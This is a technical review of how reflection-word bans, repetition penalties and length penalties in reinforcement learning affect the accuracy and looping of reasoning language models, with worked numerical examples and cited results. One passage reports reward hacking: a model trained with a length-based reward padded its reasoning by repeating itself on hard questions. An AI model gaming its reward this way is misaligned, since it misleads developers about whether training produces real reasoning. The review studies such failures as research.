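The label "reflection words" is doubtful. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training histories of open models and found that models nearly always pick it up from training text. In 18 cases where reinforcement learning started from a model that did not write "wait", accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, and the word stayed almost absent in 17 of them. When developers instead fine-tuned such models on written reasoning, 13 out of 14 began to use it.

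Kou and colleagues classify QwQ-32B and the reasoning versions of Phi-4 and Qwen3 as models that learned from written reasoning, regardless of any reinforcement learning they also had. If so, the "reinforcement-trained" models in the NoWait experiment probably learned to write "wait" by imitation, as the distilled ones did. Reinforcement learning may still have taught them to manage without the word. Testing this would require applying the full NoWait list to one model before and after its reinforcement learning.

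### Checking in other words

Banning words does little harm if the model can do the same work with other words. Wang, Feng and colleagues give an example from Qwen3-32B on an AMC problem with two equations. Without the ban, the model derived the answer five times. With the ban, it still checked its work, but less often. It discarded an impossible root as soon as it appeared and checked the final values once in both equations.

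Yu and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They used GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify whether each response contained any checking or reconsidering. When they banned the words for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, almost all the responses that had contained reflection before the ban still did. In one response, the model reached a contradiction, generated a statement that there must be a mistake in its understanding, and reread the problem.

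They also banned ordinary words such as "total", "value" and "first" as a control. On all four tests, the 7B model did worse under this ban than under the ban on reflection words. On GSM8K, it scored 88.8% with the ordinary words banned, 89.5% with reflection words banned, and 91.2% with no ban. Reflection words therefore seem easier to do without than many others, though banning them still lowered the GSM8K score. Prompting the model to avoid reflection words was unreliable and sometimes made "wait" more frequent.

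Kou and colleagues tested substitutes more directly. They took partial solutions in which every step was correct, added a short phrase and let a version of OLMo-3, a fully open model, continue. The model revised the correct step in 20.8% of cases after "Wait", 21.3% after "Hold on" and 5.5% after the neutral "Next". Another language model judged what counted as a revision, so the exact rates are uncertain. "Hold on", which NoWait doesn't ban, had about the same effect as "Wait".

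In a printed NoWait response, the image and video model QvQ-72B-Preview puts the Chinese words for "any" and "another" and the Spanish "otros" in the middle of English sentences, where the banned English words belong. The response answers a question about how a pendulum's energy changes after someone adds an object. Wang, Feng and colleagues present it as more straightforward than the original, and it is shorter, at 445 tokens instead of 2,119. Both responses give the same answer, but the original goes through the options and uses the conservation of energy, while the NoWait version describes the video and then answers without any supporting reasoning.

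Reflection words carry information about errors. Kou and colleagues gave solutions with and without a planted arithmetic mistake to the same version of OLMo-3. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of cases with a mistake and 25.4% of cases without one. Banning "wait" removes both the justified warnings and the false ones, and it lowers accuracy when the model doesn't flag real mistakes in some other way.

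Training can also eliminate the word "Wait" without penalizing it. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned a small mathematics model on 512 solutions containing sentences that opened with "Wait", until it used the word 7.5 times per thousand tokens. They then applied ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. After 400 steps, the word did not appear in a sample of 3 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Accuracy rose partly because more responses finished within the token limit, but the word also disappeared when they repeated the experiment with a much higher limit. A small model can apparently learn to do well on problems of this difficulty without the word.

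### Suppressing "wait" only when it is unlikely

Liu and colleagues looked for a way to remove only the useless checks. They used a language model to separate R1-Distill-1.5B's reflections that merely confirmed earlier steps from the rest. "Wait" and similar opening words had a lower average probability in the confirming reflections. Just before these reflections, the likely continuations often included both checking and moving on, whereas before other reflections nearly all of them were checks of some kind.

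Their rule therefore sets the probability of "wait" to zero if it is below a threshold, and otherwise leaves it alone. After line 3 of the lamp solution, "Wait" has a probability of 0.67, so a threshold of 0.3 keeps it and a threshold of 0.9 removes it. If "Wait" had a probability of 0.2 at the start of line 6, both thresholds would remove that useless check.

| Model | Accuracy, threshold 0.3 | Tokens saved | Accuracy, threshold 0.9 | Tokens saved | AIME 2024 alone, threshold 0.9 |
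|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.3 | 6.5% | −0.7 | 18.7% | −3.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B | +1.5 | 4.7% | −1.1 | 17.2% | −3.7 |
| R1-Distill-32B | +0.7 | 0.6% | −1.0 | 12.2% | −4.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.0 | 2.6% | −1.0 | 9.6% | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.2 | 2.7% | −0.6 | 8.4% | −1.6 |

*Changes in accuracy are in percentage points, averaged over AIME 2024, AMC 2023, GSM8K and MATH-500 except in the last column.*

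The low threshold does no visible harm but saves very little. The high threshold saves more but lowers accuracy by about a point on average, with most of the loss on AIME 2024. None of the AIME losses is convincing by itself, but all five models lost accuracy there. On GSM8K, no model's accuracy changed by more than 0.6 points. An average over easy and hard tests therefore understates how much the rule lowers accuracy on the problems where checking matters most.

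Blocking more words saves more tokens but lowers the score further. For R1-Distill-1.5B at a threshold of 0.9, blocking "wait" alone saved 19% of tokens and lowered the average score from 64.9% to 64.2%. Blocking "alternatively" and "but" as well saved 44% of tokens and lowered the score to 62.4%.

Liu and colleagues also used the rule, with a threshold of 0.3, on rollouts during reinforcement learning that already rewarded shorter correct answers. Applying it to a quarter of the rollouts shortened the small model's responses from 4,293 to 3,613 tokens and lowered its average accuracy over three tests from 66.6% to 65.7%. Applying it to every rollout lowered accuracy to 62.3% and made the responses hardly any shorter.

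The probability of "wait" only roughly indicates how the word is used, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of reflection overlap. *Oops, Wait* (2026) divides uses of the word by timing instead. "Wait" usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning before the probability of the answer jumps, and mostly introduces a double-check or a summary afterwards. This agrees with Kang and colleagues' finding that most reflection after a first answer changes nothing, and it suggests that a ban starting after the jump would be safer than one covering the whole response.

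### Penalising early changes of approach

Some reflection words, especially "alternatively", introduce a new approach more often than a check. A model that changes approach too soon may abandon a good idea before working it out, which researchers call *underthinking*. *SmartSwitch* (2025) counted such premature switches in models distilled from R1 and found more of them on harder problems and in wrong answers. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that accuracy on the AIME falls as the number of reflection words rises. Problem difficulty could explain both findings, as it could the earlier counts of "however" and "alternatively" in wrong responses.

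*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) tests whether fewer early switches help. Its method lowers the logits of switching words, but only near the start of each line of thought. The recommended settings are a penalty of 3 for the first 600 tokens, after which the model can switch without penalty. A penalty of 3 still left "Wait" a 9% chance in the lamp example, so the model can switch earlier if the switching word was very likely before the penalty. The aim is to make the model pursue each idea for longer, which does not necessarily shorten the response. The paper reports that the penalty helped QwQ-32B-Preview, an early version of QwQ, on all of the paper's difficult test sets.

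Liu and colleagues tried the same settings on five later models and found almost no effect: average accuracy changed by between −0.8 and +1.0 points, and length by less than 4%. They penalised only "wait", to match their own method, and not "alternatively", so this was not a full test of the original idea. When they removed the time limit for R1-Distill-1.5B, the penalty covered the whole response and acted like a mild ban, reducing tokens by 22% and accuracy by 1.0 point.

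Two more methods avoid an outright ban. *NEAT* (2026) lowers the probability of five reflection words without excluding them. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) argues that NoWait can disrupt a model's reasoning and reduce its accuracy. In its own method, when the model writes "wait" or "alternatively", the program checks whether the reasoning so far is sufficient and stops it only if it is. The model can then still write line 4 of the lamp solution, and the decision about line 6 depends on whether the problem is already solved.

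## When does a repetition penalty stop loops, and when does it block needed restatement?

A repetition penalty makes any token less likely once the model has written it, so it affects both an endless loop and the second and third "48" in the lamp solution. It tends to help when the model is looping and the penalty applies only to long copied passages. It does the most harm when it applies to single tokens or very short phrases in long reasoning.

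### Why reasoning models loop

At a temperature of 0, a model always writes its most likely token, so random sampling can't break it out of a loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran nine open reasoning models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems with no repetition penalty. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. All the models looped at low temperatures, and the loops largely disappeared at higher ones. At a temperature of 0, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 looped in 76% of its responses, and the 32-billion-parameter version in 37%.

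Distilled models can loop far more than the models they imitate. OpenThinker3-1.5B, trained on QwQ-32B's reasoning, looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in 4%. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). Pipis and colleagues conclude that loops come largely from what the smaller model failed to learn.

The lamp problem illustrates one way this happens. Suppose that in the training text, line 2 leads to a useful new step 70% of the time and to a restatement of the 48 lamps 30% of the time. A weak model can't tell which of five possible steps is the useful one, so it splits that 70% evenly and gives each step 14%. The restatement, still at 30%, is now the most likely option, and at a temperature of 0 the model will produce it every time it returns to this point. Pipis and colleagues prove that a model trained to predict text spreads its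 probability like this when it can't distinguish the options. They also trained a small model to find a path through a simple network with five branches, and it fell into such loops. At a temperature of 0 it reached the goal in about 5% of cases, although picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%.

A model can also loop by repeating a mistake. On one AIME problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made the same error, reached a contradiction and started again. In the network task, a small accidental preference for one branch tended to persist each time the model returned to the junction.

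Each repeat then makes the next one more likely. In the network task, one looping example per thousand in the training data was enough for the probability of another repeat to approach 1 as a loop went on.

Developers usually advise users to avoid loops by raising the temperature. Pipis and colleagues cite the model pages of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B for this advice, and *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.5 to 0.7 as the usual minimum for such models. A higher temperature doesn't penalise any surface feature, so it doesn't block needed restatement. But it also doesn't teach the model the step it was missing. In a version of the network task whose training examples also tried wrong branches, the small model took 67 steps on average at a temperature of 1, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Some users also need low temperatures to get the same output every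 time, for example when looking for a bug, and a penalty is the obvious alternative for them.

### What each penalty counts

Keskar and colleagues introduced the repetition penalty in 2019 with CTRL, an early language model. In the form that *MAGA-Bench* (2026) gives, it divides the logit of every token that has already appeared by a number θ greater than 1. This goes wrong for negative logits, because dividing −5 by 1.3 gives −3.85, which makes the token more likely. According to *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026), the widely used programs for running models therefore treat the two cases separately:

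new logit = old logit ÷ θ, if the old logit is positive or zero

new logit = old logit × θ, if it is negative

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 1.1 to 1.3 as the typical range for θ. The penalty depends only on whether a token has appeared, so a token used once is penalized as much as one used a hundred times.

OpenAI's interface for developers offers two penalties that subtract instead of dividing. The presence penalty, β, is a fixed amount for any token that has appeared, and the frequency penalty, α, grows with every use:

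new logit = old logit − α × number of earlier uses − β (if the token has appeared)

An n-gram is a run of n tokens in a row. N-gram blocking prevents the model from writing any n-gram twice. If each word is one token and n is 2, the model can't write "48 lamps" in line 3 of the lamp solution, because line 2 already contains it. With a large n, blocking prevents only long repeats.

The LZ penalty of Ginart and colleagues looks at both runs of tokens and how recent they are. It takes its name from Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a file by replacing a repeated passage with a pointer to an earlier copy. Such a method needs few bits for a token that continues a copied passage and many for a new one. The penalty adds this difference to the logit, so predictable repeats lose ground to everything else:

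new logit = old logit + strength × adjustment

- If the token has not appeared within the window (the last 512 tokens or so), the adjustment is log₂(vocabulary size), or about 17.
- If it last appeared δ tokens ago but doesn't continue a copied run, the adjustment is log₂(δ).
- If it continues a run of l tokens that the model also wrote d tokens ago, the adjustment is log₂(1 + (d − l − 1)/(l × d)) − 1, which lies between −1 and 0.

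### A correct digit against a wrong one

Suppose the model is about to restate a result. The correct digit has a logit of 5.0, because an earlier line derived it, and a wrong digit that has not appeared has a logit of 4.2. If the model samples from only these two, it writes the correct digit 69% of the time. A repetition penalty of 1.3 reduces the correct digit's logit to 5.0 ÷ 1.3 = 3.85 and leaves the wrong digit's at 4.2, so the model now writes the correct digit only 41% of the time.

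The table compares the penalties on this example. It assumes that the correct digit has appeared ten times, most recently 100 tokens ago.

| Penalty | Setting | Correct digit's chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 69% |
| Repetition | 1.3 | 41% |
| Presence | 0.5 | 57% |
| Frequency | 0.3 per use | 10% |
| N-gram blocking | any n | 69%, or 0% if the digit completes an earlier n-gram |
| LZ | strength 0.15 | 32%, or 14% if the digit continues a copied run of three tokens |

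The example is deliberately unfavourable, since all ten digits soon appear in a long calculation. Once both digits have appeared, the presence penalty lowers their logits equally and changes nothing. The repetition penalty divides both logits by 1.3, and the correct digit keeps a 65% chance. If the wrong digit last appeared 200 tokens ago, the LZ penalty leaves the correct digit at 66%, or at 39% if the correct digit continues the copied run. The frequency penalty can still favour the wrong digit, because some digits appear much more often than others. Even at 0.1 per use, the correct digit falls behind once it has been used ten more times than its rival.

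Whether a penalty blocks a needed repeat also depends on the model's confidence. A model that is 99.9% sure of a digit gives it a logit lead of 6.9 over its rival. The LZ penalty's adjustments range from about −1 to 17, so at a strength of 0.15 it can reduce any lead by at most 2.7, and the digit still has a probability above 98%. The frequency penalty has no such limit. At 0.3 per use, it removes the whole lead once the digit has been used 23 more times than its rival.

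These penalties affect mathematics and code more than ordinary prose. A writer can replace a repeated "big" with "large", but 48 has no synonym, and a program that calls a variable "price" in one line and "cost" in the next will usually fail. Brackets, equals signs and spaces recur even more often. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* (2026) makes a similar point about names and grammatical words, which a penalty can suppress along with real loops. Words that have substitutes are the easiest to avoid repeating, but they often matter least to a calculation.

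The repetition penalty's effect also depends on where a model's logits sit relative to zero, a defect that *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* examines. That position is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If both logits in the example were higher by 10, the correct digit would still have a 69% chance without a penalty, but only 7% with a penalty of 1.3. The same setting can therefore be mild for one model and severe for another.

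### Tests on two reasoning models

Ginart and colleagues compared the LZ penalty with the repetition and frequency penalties on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The models answered GPQA and AIME questions at temperatures from 0 to 1, with five runs per setting and a limit of 24,000 tokens. The LZ penalty had a strength of 0.15, a window of 512 tokens and a buffer of 32 tokens (the recent text it compares with the window). The researchers counted a response as looping only if both a search for exact repeats and GPT-4o found a loop.

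With the LZ penalty, loops almost disappeared at every temperature, and QwQ-32B scored between 61% and 64% on GPQA throughout. With no penalty, it scored 57% at a temperature of 0 and about 62% at the higher temperatures. The LZ penalty therefore made the model about as accurate at a temperature of 0 as it was at higher temperatures without a penalty.

The repetition penalty reduced looping somewhat, but even at its best setting, up to about 4% of low-temperature responses looped, depending on the model and test. Raising it further made looping worse, and at 1.5, QwQ-32B looped in more than 60% of its GPQA responses at every temperature. Ginart and colleagues explain that a strong repetition penalty keeps the model from using basic tokens such as spaces and full stops, which makes the text incoherent. The penalty for a token also stops growing after its first use, so it doesn't get stronger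 as a loop continues.

The frequency penalty failed even at low settings, and higher settings brought AIME accuracy to zero or close to it. It also produced its own kind of loop. In one response from QwQ-32B, with a penalty of 0.3 per use, the model repeated a token until the penalty on it grew too large, then switched to another token and repeated that. The penalty on a token grows with every use, and reasoning that runs to thousands of tokens uses common words and symbols hundreds of times, so a setting that does little in a short chat reply can ruin a long solution.

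Ginart and colleagues credit the LZ penalty's success to its sensitivity to the length and distance of a repeat. But by their formula, once there is a copied run, its length changes the penalty by at most 0.15 at this strength. The success may owe more to the penalty's upper limit and to the fact that it covers only recent text. A limited penalty can't block a restatement that the model rates as very likely, but it can change which token is chosen at the start of a loop, before the repeated text becomes very likely too.

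The evidence for the LZ penalty is still narrow. It comes from the researchers who invented the penalty and covers two models and two tests, neither of which requires long programs. They say a strength of 0.2 is sometimes too high and 0.1 sometimes too low, which leaves little room for error on a new model. They also expect the penalty to cause trouble when a request calls for repetition, such as writing the letter "a" 100 times. The penalty adds less than 1% to the computing required, even for a small model.

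A penalty on tokens can't stop every loop. On one AIME problem, at a temperature of 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly derived the same fact in different words before it got stuck repeating a single statement. A penalty could have broken up the exact repeats, but the model might have kept restating the fact in other ways. When Pipis and colleagues had QwQ-32B continue from just before the final loop, at the same temperature, it made substantial progress. The smaller model lacked the next step, which a penalty on repeated text can't supply.

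### When training rewards the loop

A penalty can also act on repetition during reinforcement learning. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) report the clearest success in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, which had already learned to imitate long reasoning from QwQ-32B-Preview, with a reward based on correctness and length. A correct answer earned 2 points if it was very short and 1 if close to the length limit. A wrong answer lost 10 points if it was very short and almost none if close to the limit. The aim was to make the model think longer about problems it could not yet solve.

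After enough training, the model began to game the reward by repeating itself to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions. It also wrote "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it was trying fewer new approaches.

Yeo and colleagues added a penalty that subtracted 0.05 points for each token in the second copy of any 40-token run. A response with one copied run therefore lost 40 × 0.05 = 2 points, the most a correct answer could receive. The model trained with this penalty wrote shorter responses and did better on the tests than a model trained without it.

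They found that the penalty worked best when applied to the repeated tokens themselves rather than to the reward for the whole response. They also used a discount factor, which shrinks the penalty on earlier tokens with each step back from the repetition. With a factor of 0.99, the first token of the copied run loses about 1.7 points, but a token 500 places earlier loses only 0.01. Useful reasoning long before a loop therefore avoids most of the penalty.

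The evidence for such a strong discount is mixed. A discount factor of 0.99 on the repetition penalty raised MATH-500 accuracy to 57.8%, from 55.7% with no discount, but lowered scores on the other three tests by about a point each. A factor of 0.999, which spreads the penalty more widely, did better than no discount on three of the four tests.

*AdaThink-Med* (2025) reports a larger gain from a repetition penalty. Its method trains models to adapt the length of their reasoning to medical questions. Without the penalty, Llama-3.1-8B filled its whole limit of 1,024 tokens with repeated phrases, and its average accuracy on six tests was 13.3%. With an n-gram penalty, accuracy was 55.6% and responses averaged 64 tokens. Qwen-2.5 models did not fall into these loops even without the penalty, so the need for it depends on the model as well as the reward.

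### When training penalises ordinary phrases

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, tried a similar idea with the opposite result. Their method rewards a model for correct responses that are shorter than its earlier correct ones. In one experiment, they also subtracted a repetition penalty:

penalty = 1.0 × (tokens in repeated 3-grams ÷ all tokens in the response)

The table shows accuracy for the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, with average response length in tokens in brackets.

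| Test | Original model | HAPO | HAPO with repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.7% (2,066) | 79.1% (661) | 73.6% (404) |
| MATH-500 | 79.2% (6,449) | 81.1% (2,978) | 73.1% (2,782) |
| AIME 2024 | 29.4% (14,615) | 26.6% (8,171) | 17.7% (6,996) |

The repetition penalty lowered accuracy by another 5.5 points on GSM8K, 8.0 on MATH-500 and 8.9 on AIME 2024. Shorter responses alone probably don't explain this. On MATH-500, HAPO had already removed more than half of the tokens without lowering accuracy, while the repetition penalty removed only another 7%. Some of the drop could be variation between training runs, since other changes to the reward also moved the scores in ways that Huang and colleagues did not expect, but accuracy fell on all three tests.

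The size of the n-gram is the most obvious difference from Yeo and colleagues' experiment. A 40-token passage that occurs twice word for word is nearly always a copy, but a repeated run of three tokens can be just a common phrase like "the value of" or a short equation like "x = 5". If each word is one token and capitals don't matter, the lamp solution repeats no 40-gram and only one 3-gram, "the 48 lamps", in lines 3 and 4. A 3-gram penalty would therefore fall on the line that makes the correction and not on the useless check in line 6.

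A 3-gram penalty also indirectly discourages length. The more a model has written, the more likely its next three tokens have already occurred together earlier in the text. Long solutions to hard problems will therefore tend to have a high share of repeated 3-grams even without looping.

The repetition penalty was also weighted heavily enough that a wrong response could outscore a correct one. With HAPO's length reward alone, a correct response always scores at least 0.3 and a wrong one at most 0. But if 40% of the tokens in a long, correct response belong to repeated 3-grams, the penalty can lower its score to −0.1. That is below the score of a short, wrong response with no repeats, so training would favour the wrong answer.

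Huang and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong, and suggest a lower weight and longer n-grams. A lower weight would rank correct responses above wrong ones again, but it might help less when both responses in a pair are correct. They used GRPO with only two responses per problem, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the weight matters for such a pair only relative to the length reward. Longer n-grams would address the problem more directly, because ordinary restatements would no longer count as repetition.

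Finally, the studies differ in whether there was a loop to stop. Under Yeo and colleagues' reward, a model could score higher by padding its responses, and the model trained in *AdaThink-Med* had collapsed into repetition. HAPO rewards short responses, so it gave its model no incentive to pad, and Huang and colleagues report no loops that needed fixing. If a model isn't looping, a repetition penalty can only act on other repeats, some of which are needed for the solution.

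A penalty aimed at a real problem can fail to fix it, because the model may learn to satisfy the rule in some other way. *Bayesian Repetition Penalty* reports that when training included a frequency-based penalty, the model avoided the penalty by switching to rare words, and its text became fragmented.

Pipis and colleagues tested a way to discourage repeated decisions instead of repeated words. In their network task, they changed the training examples so that a branch became slightly less likely once the path had already tried it. At a temperature of 0, the trained model never took the same branch twice and solved every test case, while a model trained on the unchanged examples solved 44%. Each branch in this task is a single token, so a program can easily detect a retry. Retries are much harder to detect in written mathematics, because a model can rephrase a failed idea or use the same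 wording for a new one.

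## How does a length penalty in training decide which steps disappear?

A length penalty in reinforcement learning lowers the score of a whole rollout, so it penalizes necessary and unnecessary steps alike. Over many rollouts, a step tends to remain if it raises the chance of a correct answer enough to outweigh the penalty on its tokens. Some newer methods target particular steps. This can shorten responses further, but it is less clear how much the targeting itself helps accuracy.

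### One score for every token

Suppose a rollout reaches the correct answer halfway through and then checks it three more times. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, write its effect on the model under GRPO, to a first approximation, as

update = advantage × (push towards the text up to the answer + push towards the text after it)

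A positive advantage makes both the solution and the three checks more likely, and a negative one makes both less likely. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* calls this *credit confounding*.

Padding can therefore grow even when the reward does not favour it. Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no earlier reasoning training, with a reward for correct answers and correct format. Among rollouts for the same problem, correct ones repeated their answers more often than wrong ones. As accuracy rose during training, checking words became more frequent both before and after the first correct answer. The extra checks before that answer may have helped the model find it, but those after it could only confirm it or lead the model away from it.

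A single update can't separate a needed step from padding, but thousands of updates partly can. Suppose the model includes a certain check in some rollouts and omits it in others. Training makes the check more likely if the rollouts that include it score higher on average. If the penalty subtracts a fixed weight per token from every rollout's reward, the check gains ground when

necessity > weight × tokens that the check adds

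If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the length penalty is 0.2 per thousand tokens, a 300-token check adds 0.06 to the penalty, so it raises the expected reward only if it makes a correct answer more likely by over 6 percentage points.

This would be a reasonable way to choose if the model always knew which situation it was in. If a 300-token check corrects a wrong answer one time in fifty, its average necessity is 0.02, less than the penalty for its length. A model that can recognise that case will learn to keep the check there and drop the other 49, while a model that can't will drop all fifty. The averaging is also slow and noisy, because the experiments described below sample only 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, and those rollouts differ in many ways besides the check.

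### Four rollouts under six formulas

The reward formula determines how much a length penalty counts against a long, correct solution. The table gives the advantage of each of four invented rollouts for one problem, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Two rollouts are correct, with 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, and two are wrong, with 1,500 and 3,000.

| Length rule | Correct, 2,000 | Correct, 6,000 | Wrong, 1,500 | Wrong, 3,000 |
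|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.500 | +0.500 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| Every rollout loses 0.2 per thousand tokens | +0.725 | −0.075 | −0.175 | −0.475 |
| Only correct rollouts lose 0.2 per thousand tokens | +0.500 | −0.300 | −0.100 | −0.100 |
| No reward beyond 4,000 tokens | +0.750 | −0.250 | −0.250 | −0.250 |
| Correct rollouts earn 1 up to 2,000 tokens, then 1 − 0.2 × ln(tokens ÷ 2,000) | +0.555 | +0.335 | −0.445 | −0.445 |
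| Correct rollouts earn 1 − 0.4 × sigmoid(z) | +0.492 | +0.308 | −0.400 | −0.400 |

The second row shows the plain penalty, with rewards of 0.6, −0.2, −0.3 and −0.6, which average −0.125. The long, correct solution scores below that average, so training makes it less likely, as it did with the longest correct rollout for the lamp problem. *DRPO* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a length penalty lowers the advantage of a correct but long response from 1 to −0.17.

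The plain penalty also raises the advantage of the short, wrong rollout from −0.5 to −0.175, so training discourages it less. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in a model that generates queries for a recommendation system. A response may be short because the user's intent is obvious, or because the model guessed a popular query and ignored the input. As training kept pushing for shorter responses, the reasoning disappeared before the model had learned to base its queries on the input without reasoning first.

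Penalizing only the correct rollouts removes the reward for short guesses, but it doesn't protect long solutions. In the third row, the 6,000-token solution loses 1.2, which is more than the reward for a correct answer, and now scores lower than either wrong rollout. A hard limit, which *DLER* (2025) calls a truncation penalty, gives this solution the same reward as a wrong answer.

The rules in the last two rows keep the penalty small relative to the reward for a correct solution. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write code, uses the logarithmic rule with a free allowance of tokens. In the final rule, z is a rollout's length minus the average length of the correct rollouts, divided by the standard deviation of those rollouts' lengths. The two correct solutions have z-values of −1 and +1. The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), turns these into 0.269 and 0.731,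 so the rewards are 0.892 and 0.708, and the wrong rollouts get 0. Both correct solutions have positive advantages, and the shorter one's is larger. The sigmoid is always below 1, so a correct solution loses less than 0.4 however long it is.

Even this rule pushes long solutions down when every rollout is correct. If the 1,500- and 3,000-token rollouts had been right too, the four rewards would range from 0.887 for the shortest to 0.665 for the longest, the 6,000-token solution, which would have an advantage of −0.141. GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation, which makes this one −1.63. In the mixed group, the same division gives each wrong answer −0.99, so the longest correct solution to an easy problem is pushed down more than a wrong answer to a harder one.

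Developers disagree about what to do with such groups. *FrogNano* discards any group whose rollouts all have the same task reward, so length matters only when the model sometimes fails. This protects long solutions to easy problems, but those are also the solutions most likely to contain padding. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (Tan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the groups but raises any negative advantage of a correct rollout to the smallest positive advantage in the group. Under the plain penalty in the table, this would raise the long solution's advantage from −0.075 to +0.725, the only positive value in the group, and remove the preference for the shorter solution.

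### Two faults in mixing length with correctness

*Think Dense, Not Long* analyses the rule in the third row, where only correct rollouts pay for length, and finds two faults in it. For a correct rollout, the advantage works out as

advantage = (1 − pass rate) − weight × (own length − pass rate × average length of correct rollouts)

The pass rate is the share of the group's rollouts that are correct. In the example it is 0.5, and the correct rollouts average 4,000 tokens. The formula therefore compares the 6,000-token solution with a length of 2,000 instead of 4,000, which gives it an advantage of 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 instead of 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1. The wrong rollouts lower the baseline because they have no length penalty, an effect the paper calls the *dilution of the length baseline*.

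Dilution preserves the rule's ranking of correct solutions. The 2,000-token solution also loses 0.4, falling from +0.9 to +0.5, so the gap between the two stays at 0.8. But the advantage of being correct shrinks, and it shrinks most when correct solutions are long.

The other fault is a *mismatch between difficulty and penalty*. Hard problems often need long solutions, so a fixed penalty per token reduces the reward for a correct answer more on hard problems than on easy ones. A developer who lowers the penalty to protect solutions to hard problems leaves almost all the padding in solutions to easy ones.

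The paper's remedy, called DDCA, calculates correctness and length separately. Each rollout gets a correctness advantage, its own correctness minus the average of the others in the group. Correct rollouts also get a length term:

advantage = correctness advantage − β × pass rate × (own length score − average length score of the other correct rollouts)

The length score is sigmoid(z) from the last row of the table, and β sets its strength. With β at 0.3, the four rollouts have advantages of +0.74, +0.60, −0.67 and −0.67. On a problem the model rarely solves, the pass rate is close to 0 and the length term almost disappears. On a problem it always solves, the correctness advantage is zero and only length matters, so DDCA deliberately penalizes the longer solutions that *FrogNano* leaves alone.

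The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, with average tokens in brackets. Training used past AIME and AMC problems.

| Test | Original | Trained without a penalty | Plain length penalty | DDCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.2% (1,683) | 85.1% (1,921) | 76.1% (421) | 85.0% (1,211) |
| MATH-500 | 85.0% (4,662) | 86.1% (4,166) | 84.3% (3,069) | 86.2% (3,248) |
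| AMC 2023 | 71.8% (7,945) | 76.1% (6,953) | 74.5% (5,336) | 76.3% (5,556) |
| AIME 2025 | 21.9% (12,158) | 25.0% (11,202) | 23.3% (10,160) | 26.5% (9,616) |

DDCA kept the accuracy of training without a penalty and used 19% fewer tokens on average. On DeepScaleR-1.5B, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning, it used 26% fewer tokens, and average accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 72.5% without a penalty.

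Compared with training without a penalty, the plain penalty lowered accuracy by 9.0 points on GSM8K, the easiest test, and by 1.7 on AIME 2025. For DeepScaleR, the losses were 10.0 and 3.3 points. If a fixed weight is too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones, the largest loss should have been on AIME. One likely reason for the reverse pattern is that the plain penalty used GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. When every rollout is correct, as happens most often on easy problems, this division magnifies small differences in length. DDCA doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so some of its benefit may come from that difference and not from either remedy.

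The paper also removed each remedy in turn. Dropping the pass rate from the formula lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.5% to 21.9% but hardly changed it on MATH-500, which supports the idea that hard problems need a lighter penalty. Mixing correct and wrong rollouts in the length comparison again changed accuracy by at most about a point on either test, but lengthened responses by 22% on MATH-500 and 16% on AIME 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that dilution makes the penalty too severe, because a harsher penalty should have shortened responses.

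In a separate test of different values of β, DDCA scored between 23.1% and 24.9% on AIME 2025, below the 26.5% in the main results. Some of its 4.6-point gain over the original model could therefore be variation between training runs.

### Estimating what each step contributes

DDCA is gentler to long solutions, but it still gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* introduces SWAP, which tries to charge each step according to how little it contributed. It cuts the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens, ending at a line break, with at most 25 steps per response. After each step, it measures how probable the model finds the correct answer, which the developer knows during training. More precisely, it takes the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

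gain of a step = log-probability of the correct answer after the step − log-probability before it

A rollout pays a length penalty only if it is longer than the median correct rollout in its group. The total penalty is the excess as a fraction of that median, so a response 50% over the median pays 0.5. SWAP divides this total among the steps:

share of a step ∝ e^(−gain ÷ τ)

A step that makes the correct answer less likely receives a larger share of the length penalty than one that makes it more likely. The constant τ sets how strongly a step's share depends on this change in likelihood.

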